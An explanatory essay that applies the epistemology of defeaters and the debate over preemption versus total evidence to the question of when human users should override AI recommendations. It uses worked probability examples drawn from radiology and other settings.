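# Defeaters for AI recommendations: how users can tell when to override an AI system

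## What a defeater is and when an AI system has authority

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for believing something. A driver whose fuel gauge shows half a tank has reason to believe it, but has less reason after a mechanic says that the needle sticks. The same can happen with AI recommendations. Hospitals and employers give their staff AI systems that mark up scans or score job candidates, and the staff often cannot check the output themselves. If the system is usually right, they have a reason to follow its recommendation. Sometimes, though, they also have information that the output is wrong, or that the system is unreliable on the case at hand, and must decide whether to override the system by acting against its recommendation.

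According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts, since a contract can meet every ordinary condition and still be void because of fraud. Epistemologists borrowed the word from Hart in the 1950s. The philosopher John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning* that AI researchers, who did not know the philosophical work, rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s while trying to program machines to reason. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) applied the idea to users who depend on an AI system's output and proposed that designers give those users defeaters.

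### Justification that a person can lose

Someone sees a wall that looks grey and concludes that it is grey, but the wall is white and only looks grey because the light is dim. Pollock uses this case to show that a conclusion can be reasonable on the evidence and still need to be given up when more evidence comes in. After learning about the dim light, the person still accepts the premise that the wall looks grey but rejects the conclusion that it is grey. This isn't possible with a valid deductive argument, where anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

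McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, distinguishes defeat from forgetting. Someone who forgets the evidence no longer has a ground for the belief. In defeat, the person still has the ground, but it justifies the belief less or not at all. This describes the AI user quite well, because the recommendation is still on the screen and the user has to judge how much weight it still deserves.

A defeater may be partial, leaving a belief less justified but still justified. Further information may also cancel a defeater and restore the lost justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such information a defeater-defeater. For example, if the driver had the gauge replaced last week, the mechanic's remark about the needle is no longer a reason to doubt the gauge.

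### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock divided defeaters into two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not, in this case, show what it normally shows, whether or not the conclusion is true.

In the usual example of undercutting, a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and believes they are red. The superintendent then explains that red lamps shine on the line to reveal hairline cracks. The visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red, but has gained no reason for thinking they are another color, because red widgets would also look red under the lamps. If the superintendent had instead said that the factory makes only white widgets, that would have been a rebutting defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*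 notes that the red light already appears in the work of Roderick Chisholm, whose account of perception Pollock developed.

In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt the connection between evidence and a conclusion. Someone who infers "it is red" from "it looks red", for example, relies on the thing not looking red unless it is red, and a reason to doubt this would undercut the inference. The same account applies to testimony, and one of Pollock's examples is close to the AI case. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the listener trusts, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. The listener loses the support that Herbert's word provided but gains no evidence that all swans are white, since an incompetent man can be right by accident.

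An AI system that reads chest scans can take Herbert's place. If it marks a scan as showing a tumour but a biopsy finds no cancer cells, the radiologist has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that there is no tumour. If the radiologist instead learns that the scan came from a portable machine whose make is missing from the system's training data, that is an undercutting defeater. It gives the radiologist reason to doubt the system's reliability on scans like this one, but the patient may still have a tumour. A difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it now receives is called covariate shift, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that signs of it will generally undercut rather than rebut.

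A radiologist who hears about the portable machine and concludes that the patient is healthy has made a mistake. The news only weakens the mark on the scan as evidence of disease, and the radiologist would still need other evidence to conclude that the patient is healthy.

Both types of defeater can occur together. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, who had to report the alert to Soviet command, judged it a false alarm. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, he had two grounds. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which was a reason to think the report false. He also distrusted the system, which undercut the report so far as his distrust was well founded. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm.

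Philosophers still argue about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon imagines a milk taster who believes she judges milk by taste but actually judges it by smell. In the version McGrath discusses, she receives misleading information that she is hallucinating a smell. On Pollock's account, this undercuts her belief that the milk is fine. Sturgeon disagrees because the taster doesn't know she relies on smell, and he concludes that undercutting requires a belief about the source of one's belief. McGrath replies that Sturgeon has found a separate phenomenon, which McGrath calls higher-order defeat, and that Pollock's account is right wherever a person infers a conclusion from a premise. A radiologist who reasons "the system marked a tumour, so there is probably a tumour" is making such an inference, so Pollock's account seems to cover the ordinary AI case. Sturgeon's worry applies more strongly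 to a radiologist who saw the marked scan before forming an opinion and can no longer tell how much of that opinion came from the system.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must have noticed a defeater for it to count. Some treat defeaters as facts, which can prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge even if the believer has never heard of them. Others treat them as mental states of the believer, which take away justification itself. An intermediate kind, which Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, and others call a normative defeater, is evidence that the person does not have but should have had. Graf's example is an unopened letter about the whereabouts of a friend whom a person believes to be in town. If the letter is on the person's own desk, it may be something they ought to have read. If it is on a colleague's desk, it is available, but nobody is at fault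 for not reading it, and if it is at the post office, it is not even available. Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on what is within the believer's own perspective, typically deny that an unread letter can be a defeater.

For AI users, the dispute is mostly about blame. The crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking it for a military aircraft, had a log of commercial flights at hand but missed the entry. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think the crew is more blameworthy than a hiring manager who follows a wrong score because there is no time to watch the recorded interview. Whichever view of justification is right, users can base an override only on information they are aware of.

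### Kotzen's probabilistic definitions

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen defined both types in terms of probability, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply his definitions to AI systems. In these definitions, H is the hypothesis, here that the patient has a tumour, and ¬H is its negation. E is the evidence for H, here that the system marked the scan. D is the candidate defeater, and K is the user's background knowledge. The term p(H) is the probability of H before the user learns E or D, and p(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

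D is a rebutting defeater (Kotzen's word is "opposing") for the support that E gives to H when both of these hold:

p(H | E & D) < p(H | E)

p(H | D) < p(H)

D is a rebutting defeater when it lowers the probability of a tumour both for someone who has seen the system's output and for someone who has not. The negative biopsy meets both conditions. The news about the portable machine lowers the probability for a radiologist who was relying on the system but doesn't change it for anyone else, so it is not a rebutting defeater.

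D is an undercutting defeater when

dc(E, H, K) > dc(E, H, K & D)

Here dc is the degree of confirmation, a measure of how strongly E supports H given what the user knows. D undercuts if adding it to the background knowledge makes the support weaker. There are several ways to measure support, and Kotzen prefers the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

dc(E, H, K) = log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | ¬H & K) ]

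The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Its logarithm is positive when E supports H and negative when E counts against H. When the ratio is 1, the logarithm is 0 and E doesn't support either side. The plain ratio works just as well for comparing two degrees of support.

In an invented example, half of all patients scanned have a tumour, and the system marks 95% of the scans that show one and 5% of those that don't. The ratio is 95/5, or 19, and a mark raises the probability of a tumour from 50% to 95%. On scans from the portable machine, the system marks 60% of the tumours and 40% of the healthy lungs, so the ratio drops to 1.5 and a mark raises the probability only to 60%. A negative biopsy that is ten times as probable without a tumour as with one leaves the system's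 ratio at 19 but cuts the odds of a tumour from 19 to 1 down to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. In this example, the fact about the machine lowered the probability slightly more than the direct evidence against the tumour did. But a system that does no better than chance leaves the radiologist at the original 50%, while enough negative tests can push the probability close to zero.

The same piece of news can also be both kinds of defeater. If the hospital sends its portable machine only to patients who are unlikely to have cancer, the make of the machine is evidence about both the patient and the system. Kotzen allows for such hybrids.

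Under the undercutting definition, any drop in support counts as a defeater, however small. Learning that the system's accuracy on some kind of scan is 94% rather than 95% is, strictly, an undercutting defeater. A user who finds a defeater therefore also needs some idea of how much it reduces support before deciding whether to override the system.

In *Arguments and Their Strength*, Verheij describes Pollock's approach to the strength of arguments as anti-probabilistic and observes that it has won far fewer followers than Pollock's concepts of reasons and defeaters. Verheij keeps those concepts but stays within standard probability theory. The probabilistic version is better suited to AI recommendations, since developers usually report a system's performance as a rate.

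### Epistemic authority and the single case

A defeater needs something to defeat, and the examples so far presuppose that the system's output is highly valuable to its user. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) defines a recognised epistemic authority as one whom a person correctly believes to be much better placed than that person to reach the truth, or a related good such as understanding, in a certain domain at a certain time.

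The definition includes "correctly" because people may revere a charlatan or overlook someone who knows better. "Much better placed" rules out small advantages. Jäger remarks that if one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally consider the first an authority for the second. How large the gap must be depends on the subject and the stakes. The definition specifies a time because authority can lapse. For example, a patient whose once sensible doctor starts prescribing 4,000 pills a day should look for another doctor.

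Jäger writes mainly about people, and treats the authority of instruments as arguably derived from the people behind them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the idea of authority to AI systems. Lange starts from a fuller version of Jäger's definition, which also requires the authority to be able and prepared to help the person reach the truth. Lange thinks that some AI systems could qualify but that few existing ones easily do, because they need continuing checks on reliability and some means for users to detect defeaters, as well as accuracy. Narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

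A good track record gives a user reason to defer through a form of inference that Pollock describes, the statistical syllogism. When things of some kind are very likely to have a certain property, one may presume that the next thing of that kind has it too, until something defeats the presumption. If a system's outputs are very likely to be correct, the user may therefore presume that this one is. The inference is good but open to defeat from the start, because each output also belongs to a narrower class, such as outputs about portable scans or about children, and the system's accuracy on that class may be quite different.

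A system's overall accuracy doesn't determine how accurate it is on a particular kind of case. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, points out that even if we know how probable something is given one property, and how probable it is given another, the probability calculus permits any value from 0 to 1 for things that have both. Imagine a system with an advertised accuracy of 95%, based on 1,000 scans of which it got 950 right. It was right on 60 of the 100 scans from the portable machine and on 890 of the other 900, which is nearly 99%. A radiologist who knows which machine took the scan should use the figure for that machine instead of the 95%.

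In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann similarly describes human expertise as superior reliability in a domain when using a particular method and the relevant input. An astronomer predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson does, but is no better at seeing the comet once it appears in the night sky. An AI system that reads chest scans may have no advantage over its user when a scan is unlike its usual input, even though its record on chest scans is excellent.

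### When the user should override: a worked example

The likelihood ratio gives a simple rule for conflicts between a user and an AI system, as long as certain assumptions hold. Suppose that before anyone examines a scan, the patient is as likely to have a tumour as not. The AI is right 95% of the time and the user 80% of the time, whether or not there is a tumour. Among patients with tumours, and likewise among those without, a mistake by the AI doesn't change the chance that the user is also mistaken. The user reaches a judgment before looking at the AI's output. Missing a tumour is as bad as reporting one that isn't there.

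The AI marks a tumour, and the user sees none. The AI's output is 95/5 = 19 times as probable if there is a tumour as if there isn't. The user's judgment is 80/20 = 4 times as probable if there is no tumour as if there is one. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of a tumour. That is a probability of 19/23, or about 83%, so the user should follow the AI.

Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 scans, the AI and the user will disagree 230 times. The AI is right in 190 of these cases (95% of 20%) and the user in the other 40 (5% of 80%). A user who always followed the AI would be right 950 times, and one who overrode it at every disagreement would be right 800 times. The user's disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is right from 95% to 83%, so it is a partial rebutting defeater, but it is too weak to justify an override.

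Then the user learns that the scan came from the portable machine, where the AI is right only 60% of the time. The AI's ratio falls to 60/40 = 1.5, while the user's is still 4. The odds that the AI is right are now 1.5 to 4, so it is right in about 27% of such disagreements, and the user should override it. The undercutting defeater reversed the decision by removing most of the weight of the AI's recommendation, without adding any information about the patient.

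| AI's accuracy on this kind of case | AI's likelihood ratio | Chance that the AI is right when an 80% user disagrees | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 83% | Follow |
| 85% | 5.7 | 59% | Follow |
| 80% | 4 | 50% | Toss-up |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | Override |

In the 85% row, the AI's error rate has tripled, which is a serious undercutting defeater, but the user should still follow its recommendation. Under these assumptions, the rule is to compare the user's accuracy with the AI's on cases of this kind. Rebutting evidence adds support to the user's judgment. If the AI's ratio is still 19 and the user's is 4, a further independent finding justifies overriding the AI only if it is more than 4.75 times as probable when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

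The result depends on each assumption. The user must still be 80% accurate under the conditions that lowered the AI's accuracy. A blurred image may affect both of them, and if the user's accuracy also drops to 60%, the calculation no longer supports an override. Independence fails wherever people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and then multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer. The calculation also treats the user's judgment as evidence to weigh alongside the AI's. Defenders of preemption would not accept this, because they hold that an authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Lange would accept it, and gives four conditions under which a user should withhold or revisit deference.

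Starting odds are rarely even outside textbooks. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has a tumour, a mark from the same 95% system means the probability of a tumour is about 16% before a radiologist has looked at the scan, because so many people are healthy that false marks outnumber true ones five to one. The full rule therefore multiplies the AI's ratio by the prior odds of its answer, then compares the result with the user's ratio.

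How bad a mistake would be affects what to do, not what to believe, and Pollock insists on keeping these apart. When two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, one should believe neither, and decide separately whether to take an umbrella. If the evidence supports two diseases equally, it may be best to treat neither, since the wrong treatment could do more harm than waiting. In the portable-scan case, the user should believe that there is probably no tumour, but a 27% chance of one remains. If missing a tumour is more than about 2.7 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, the user should order the follow-up, as the AI recommended.

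The assumption that the user knows both accuracy rates is the least likely to hold in a hospital. A radiologist may know that the scanner is unfamiliar but not whether the AI's accuracy on its scans is 90% or 60%. A radiologist who is 80% accurate should follow the AI if its accuracy is 90% and override it if its accuracy is 60%, but that 80% may be just as much of a guess.

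## The view that the AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons

In the last section's worked example, the user counted their own reading of the scan as evidence, though it was too weak to justify an override. Some philosophers think the user should not have counted it at all. They hold that once a person recognises an epistemic authority on a question, the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons on it. They call this preemption. It still allows some overrides, but it leaves the user far fewer grounds for them.

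### The track-record argument

Preemption comes from legal philosophy. People usually decide what to do by weighing the reasons for and against, but Joseph Raz noticed that they sometimes set some of those reasons aside. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory*, retells Raz's example of a soldier who receives an order that he thinks is a mistake. The soldier treats the order as a reason not to act on his own view of the merits, rather than as one more reason to weigh, however strong. Raz called this an exclusionary reason. It prevails without outweighing the reasons it excludes, because they no longer count in the decision.

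Raz thought an authority earns this treatment when people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by working from those reasons directly. The soldier may still think the order is wrong, since Raz excludes only acting on that judgment. There is less room to disagree when the authority's verdict is about what to believe, because the verdict then settles the judgment itself.

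Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in 2012. Like Raz, she argues from track records. In Lange's summary, if an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person has the best chance of being right by adopting the authority's view, and doing anything less, such as weighing their own evidence against the verdict, risks lowering their accuracy.

In the worked example, a user who always follows the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 scans. Suppose the user instead overrides it in 23 of their 230 disagreements, chosen on a hunch. On average, the AI would have been right in 19 and the user in 4, so the total falls to 935. Overriding helps only if the user can pick out disagreements in which the AI is more likely to be wrong than right.

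Jennifer Lackey, one of the main critics of preemption, thinks laypeople can sometimes tell when an authority is wrong. She suggests that they follow the authority except when they know, or are sure, that it is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that laypeople are rarely in a position to know this, and repeats Grundmann's point that they are often certain and mistaken, perhaps because they know too little about the subject. The warning seems right, but it doesn't rule out a user who is sure in only a few cases and right in most of them. The track-record argument gives no reason to stop such a user from overriding the authority in those cases.

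### The verdict as a defeater of the user's reasoning

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption differently, as a case of undercutting defeat. They argue that a layperson who hears an expert's verdict can no longer use their own reasoning about the question, and they compare the layperson to the factory visitor who hears about the red lamps. Applied to AI, this means the output is itself the defeater and undercuts the user's own reasoning, whereas in the last section a defeater counted against the output.

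Grundmann's example is Sara, a pupil who hears that, according to Einstein, there is no absolute fact about whether two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Sara knows that Einstein reasons about physics much better than she does, and that he has almost certainly considered the experiences she has in mind. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a layperson considers domain-specific evidence that the expert has already considered, in addition to the expert's judgment, the resulting judgment will deviate from the expert's.
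2. A judgment that deviates from the expert's in this way will most likely be irrational.
3. So a layperson who considers such evidence in addition to the expert's judgment will most likely end up with an irrational judgment.

Domain-specific evidence is the kind of evidence that the expert is better at assessing than the layperson. Premise 1 is about degrees of confidence. If an expert is 90% sure of something and Sara gives her own experience any weight against it, her confidence will end up slightly below 90%. Premise 2 relies on how she could have reached that lower figure. She may have counted evidence twice, used evidence that the expert had good reason to set aside, or weighed evidence badly.

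Grundmann attaches three conditions to premise 2. The layperson must have no reason to believe that they hold domain-specific evidence the expert has not considered, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's domain, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. A radiologist fails the first condition if they know about a patient's old lung infection and the AI saw only the image. The second fails when a system that measures typing speed well recommends whom to promote, because promotion decisions are outside its domain. The third may fail for a choice between surgery and watchful waiting, because both may be reasonable.

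Grundmann thinks that such failures are unusual when a layperson faces an expert. They are probably common with AI systems, because a system receives only the inputs its designers chose. One example is a study of referrals for eye disease, which Bjerring and Busch discuss in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. The AI system had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The differences between the AI and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could use the patient histories and notes they normally have.

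The same condition helps Grundmann with a worry about small differences in skill. If one of the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot was slightly more reliable than the other, preemption seems to require that the other should have deferred, ending a fruitful debate. Grundmann answers that the weaker of two near-equals should defer only after they have shared all their arguments and evidence, which they usually have not done. A specialist whose accuracy is close to an AI system's is more like Williams and Foot than like Sara.

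Lackey also disputes premise 1. She says a layperson could give their own evidence some weight and still agree with the authority by giving the authority's view much more. Hexsel replies that this works for a yes-or-no answer but not for an exact degree of confidence, which would shift if the layperson's own evidence got any weight. The reply is correct, but it narrows the argument. Many AI systems only mark a scan or leave it unmarked, and a user who weighs that mark against other evidence may well reach the same answer as the system. In that case premise 1 is false unless the user can also tell how confident to be in the mark.

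Premise 2 has a problem of its own, which shows up in the probabilities. A verdict V "screens off" evidence E from a hypothesis H when

p(H | V & E) = p(H | V)

Someone who knows V then learns nothing more about H from E. Grundmann's claim is about what a layperson may rationally use, but it is most convincing where this equation holds. In the worked example, the equation holds exactly for a user who does no better than chance, so that user's disagreement leaves confidence in the AI's verdict at 95%. If the user is right 55% of the time, disagreement lowers the figure to 94%. If the user is right 80% of the time, it falls to 83%, even though the user had only the same scan as the AI. If that user stayed 95% confident, they would expect the AI to be wrong in 5% of their disagreements, but it is wrong in 17%.

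A defender of preemption could reply that the example lets the AI make mistakes that the user doesn't share. If the AI weighed every scan perfectly and went wrong only when the scan itself was misleading, the same scans would mislead the user. An ideal expert would work this way, but a real system also makes mistakes of its own. Preemption therefore looks like a good approximation for users with little skill and a worse one for specialists. In this example, it correctly tells both to follow the AI, but it leaves the specialist too confident in the AI.

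### Preemption by AI systems

Lange calls the AI version of this view AI Preemptionism. It holds that when a user recognises an AI system as an epistemic authority in some domain, the system's output should replace the user's independent reasons for or against a claim instead of being added to them. Lange finds this even more tempting than preemption by human experts, since some narrow systems don't get tired and give more reproducible answers. But Lange rejects the view and thinks users should weigh the output together with their other evidence.

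Bjerring and Busch argue for a similar duty more briefly. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading them, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system surpasses the expert in the same respects, the expert should align with the AI. They cite a classifier that distinguished radiation damage from a returning brain tumour in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists did so in 7 and 8. Fifteen cases can't establish much, and Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will be generally superior.

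They describe the duty as prima facie, meaning that other considerations can override it. For instance, a recommended treatment might conflict with the patient's values, or the patient might have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Neither is a reason to think the AI is wrong, so a doctor could accept preemption as a rule about belief and still depart from the AI's recommendation for the patient's sake.

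Bjerring and Busch worry mainly about opacity. Older expert systems applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists, and someone could retrace the steps from a question to an answer. Training a deep neural network adjusts what may be millions of numerical weights, and even the network's designers may be unable to explain why a given scan leads to a given diagnosis. A doctor who follows such a network may have no explanation to give the patient, but in patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient are supposed to decide together using information they both understand. Bjerring and Busch do not try to resolve this conflict.

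Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether Grundmann's conditions hold. A patient can ask a doctor whether the diagnosis took an old infection into account. A user can't ask an image classifier how it weighted its inputs, but can often find out what those inputs were. If the only input was the image, the patient's history was not taken into account, and the user may still rely on it under preemption.

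Lange fears that users will not check whether a system has taken their reasons into account, because its general success may lead them to assume that it has. This is an objection to how people would apply preemption, since the view itself doesn't permit the assumption where the system's inputs show it to be false. Lange's more fundamental objection is that a doctor who gives up their own medical reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to replace it, and so may lose understanding even while gaining accuracy. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user to a mistake. This describes image classifiers better than chatbots, which give reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

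### Absurd verdicts

Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey objects that preemption gives the patient no way to refuse, because the physician's verdict has replaced the patient's own reasons, including anything the patient knows about medicine that counts against the advice. She also asks how, on this view, the advice could even strike the patient as crazy.

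A verdict can still seem crazy to a person whose own reasons it has preempted because, Grundmann says, those reasons don't vanish from the person's mind. They become unusable, but they can still produce a strong impression that the verdict is false, just as a visual illusion persists after one has learned that it is an illusion.

Zagzebski answers the main objection by arguing that an absurd verdict can defeat the patient's belief that the physician is an authority. Grundmann agrees with her about preemption but thinks it rules out this answer. If the verdict removes all weight from the patient's medical reasons, the patient can't then use those reasons against the physician. Similarly, the factory visitor who knows about the red lamps gets no further reason to believe the widgets are red by looking at them again, however vividly red they appear. To reject what the superintendent said about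 the lamps, the visitor would need an independent reason, such as a second person saying that the superintendent was lying. The patient likewise needs reasons that do not depend on medical judgment, and Grundmann argues that people usually have some.

### Checks that preemption still allows

Disagreement among experts is the most widely available of these reasons. If physicians prescribed thousands of pills at a time, most patients would have heard about it, so the fact that they haven't suggests that other physicians disagree with such a prescription. A lay user of an AI system can look for a published guideline, ask a human specialist, or consult a system that another company built from different data. Asking a second chatbot that runs on the same model adds very little, because it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

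Even other laypeople can outweigh an expert if enough of them agree. Grundmann imagines an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 laypeople, each slightly better than chance, who all independently reach the same different answer. On a yes-or-no question, the expert's likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. A layperson who is right 51% of the time has a ratio of only 51/49, or about 1.04, but multiplying 55 of those ratios together gives slightly more than 9. This calculation requires the laypeople's answers to be independent. If all 55 had relied on the same mistaken post, their agreement would count for about as much as one person's answer.

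A user can find a contradiction without any expertise in the subject. In one of Grundmann's cases, five friends share a bill of €242 and one of them calculates that each owes €450. The others can see the error without redoing the division, because a share cannot be larger than the whole bill. A user can check an AI output by comparing its parts. A summary may conflict with the table beneath it, or a recommended dose may exceed the maximum given two paragraphs earlier.

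Conflicts with knowledge from another discipline work similarly. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a layperson who can't dispute the meteorology can still point out that potatoes grow underground and that a storm is unlikely to lift them. The user of an AI system can ask what else would have to be true if the output were correct. If a staffing system assigns one nurse to two hospitals at the same hour, anyone can see the mistake, however good the system is at staffing.

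Users also know what they are experiencing. If a physician tells a patient in terrible pain that a brain scan shows no pain, the patient may reject the verdict, because feeling a pain is a different and better way to detect it than reading a scan. So a user can check whether an output depends on a claim about what they feel. If a symptom checker classes an aching lump as painless, for example, the user knows that the classification is wrong. This authority is narrow, though, because the user knows that the lump hurts but not what is causing it.

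As a further limit, Grundmann notes that nobody can accept on an expert's authority that the expert has no authority. A listener who believes a psychologist's claim that there are no experts cannot go on deferring to the psychologist. The nearest equivalent for an AI user is the system's statement of its limits. A user who reads in the documentation that a system is not intended for children's scans has no reason to let it replace anyone's judgment about a child.

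Lackey later raised the case of a physician who abuses a patient and says that the procedure is standard practice. If preemption applied, the patient would have to believe the physician. Hexsel replies that a verdict preempts only when the patient has good reason to think that the physician sincerely holds it, and that the physician's conduct may already have destroyed that reason. The same point applies to AI systems that a seller has adjusted to favour its own products, since their output may not reflect the best reading of the evidence. Preemption allows a user to ask who would profit from a recommendation.

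### The isolated patient

All these checks need information that some people don't have. Grundmann considers a patient whose community is cut off from the rest of medicine and has only one physician, so the patient has no idea what other physicians prescribe. He accepts that this patient would have no reason to reject the physician's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour, and that it would be rational to follow it.

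Grundmann may concede too much in this version. He allows that taking 40,000 pills an hour might be physically impossible but thinks that 4,000 may not be. Four thousand an hour is more than one every second, and a patient needs no medical knowledge to see that nobody could keep that up day and night for a lifetime. But Lackey's objection also works with a much smaller number. A patient could swallow a poisonous dose of forty pills a day, and the isolated patient would have no ground for refusing it.

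Appealing to high stakes doesn't solve the problem either. The patient might demand a second opinion before risking death, but as Grundmann admits, that demand would apply equally to an ordinary prescription for a dangerous illness, so it wouldn't single out the absurd one. His remaining defence is that a rational belief can still be false. Of the eight outrageous verdicts he examines, he thinks six can be rejected on grounds that survive preemption, and he accepts the other two as consequences of the view.

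Some AI users are isolated in much the same way as a person in a remote village, because they can't consult other experts before deciding. This is true of someone who has a medical chatbot at three in the morning and no doctor to call, and of an employee who has thirty seconds to confirm each recommendation.

Grundmann concedes in a footnote that full preemption requires strong reasons for regarding the source as an expert. If the evidence of expertise is weak or second-hand, the verdict only partly defeats the layperson's reasons, and the layperson may be able to reject an absurd verdict simply because it is absurd. This matters more for AI systems than for his own examples, because many users know a system's accuracy only from what its seller has told them. The concession would let those users refuse the forty pills, but it also means that full preemption doesn't apply to them.

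### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of a long addition. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, of which 29 are whole and one ends in .5. A whole-number answer is clearly a mistake, though it may be off by only a half. An answer ending in .5 might be 3,000 too high, but nobody will find this great mistake without redoing the addition.

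The distinction explains why preemption can allow some overrides and not others. An authority is useful because people don't have to repeat its reasoning. A rule to follow the authority unless it has made a great mistake would remove that advantage, since the user would have to redo the reasoning to find out whether the exception applied. An exception for clear mistakes avoids this problem. The €450 share and the nurse in two places are clear mistakes, which the user can find without knowing how the system reached its answer.

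A user who has ruled out every clear mistake in an AI's output has learned something about it, but not whether it is free of great mistakes. A scan report that names the wrong patient, or describes the left lung when the scan shows the right one, contains a clear mistake. A report that misses a small tumour may be consistent and plausible, even though the omission could be fatal.

### When a correct answer seems wrong

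People often think they see a clear mistake where there is none. Grundmann gives the example of a rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. The rope would stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that it would still lie almost on the ground. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. About 85% of people keep their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

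Grundmann thinks expert verdicts are especially likely to seem wrong, because experts are often right about things that conflict with what everyone else assumes. He therefore denies that the fact that a verdict seems wrong is itself a reason to reject it. This impression may be a useful signal in ordinary life, but he expects it to mislead laypeople when they judge what experts say.

How strongly an impression of absurdity counts against an answer depends on the system as well as the user. Suppose a user finds 60% of a system's wrong answers absurd and 10% of its right ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones will seem absurd, so only 24% of the absurd-looking answers are wrong. If the system is right half the time, 86% of them are wrong. The same impression therefore supports overriding the weak system but only taking a second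 look at the strong one's answer. Strict preemption requires giving the impression no weight, which would be correct only if right and wrong answers seemed absurd equally often.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers checked these problems with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

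The experts had written the problems and had solutions to compare with, but disagreement with those solutions was still poor evidence that Astra was wrong. Such disagreement was much better evidence against weaker systems. GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 problems under the same conditions, and some of the weaker systems' errors would have been obvious to an expert. For example, in a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions.

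Despite its record, Astra can still be wrong. Without web access it failed three more problems, wrongly rejecting two of them as unsolvable. The specialists found the errors in their own solutions by going back over the physics. Under preemption, a layperson should set aside this kind of domain-specific reasoning, and a layperson couldn't have done it here anyway. For a specialist with the time, reworking the problem was a better response to the conflict than overriding Astra or deferring to it.

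## The view that the AI's verdict is weighed with the user's other evidence

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks people should treat all experts as advisors whose testimony is one more piece of evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. The prosecution and the defence may call experts who contradict each other, and the jurors reach a verdict based on everything they have heard. Nobody tells them to give up their own view of the evidence and adopt an expert's.

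Philosophers call this the total evidence view. On this view, a person weighs an authority's verdict together with their other evidence, though the verdict may carry enough weight to settle the question almost every time. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) defends a view of the same name about disagreements between equals, and Lange applies the idea to AI systems.

### Experts as advisors

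Zagzebski supports preemption partly with experiments in which rats do better than people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest, rats always bet on green, so they are right 75% of the time. People bet on green only about 75% of the time and are right about 62.5% of the time. Zagzebski concludes that people should follow a better source every time. Lackey replies that they could do so without setting aside their other reasons, as long as the better source always outweighed those reasons. The worked example supports this, since a user who weighs both readings of the scan still follows the AI at every disagreement and is right on the same 950 scans as a user who preempts.

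The philosopher John Hardwig argues that laypeople often have no other evidence to weigh. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no way to assess the answer. Lackey responds that this person can still have evidence about how reliable the scientist is, and may accept the answer on that basis. Most patients who read an AI system's output are in the same position.

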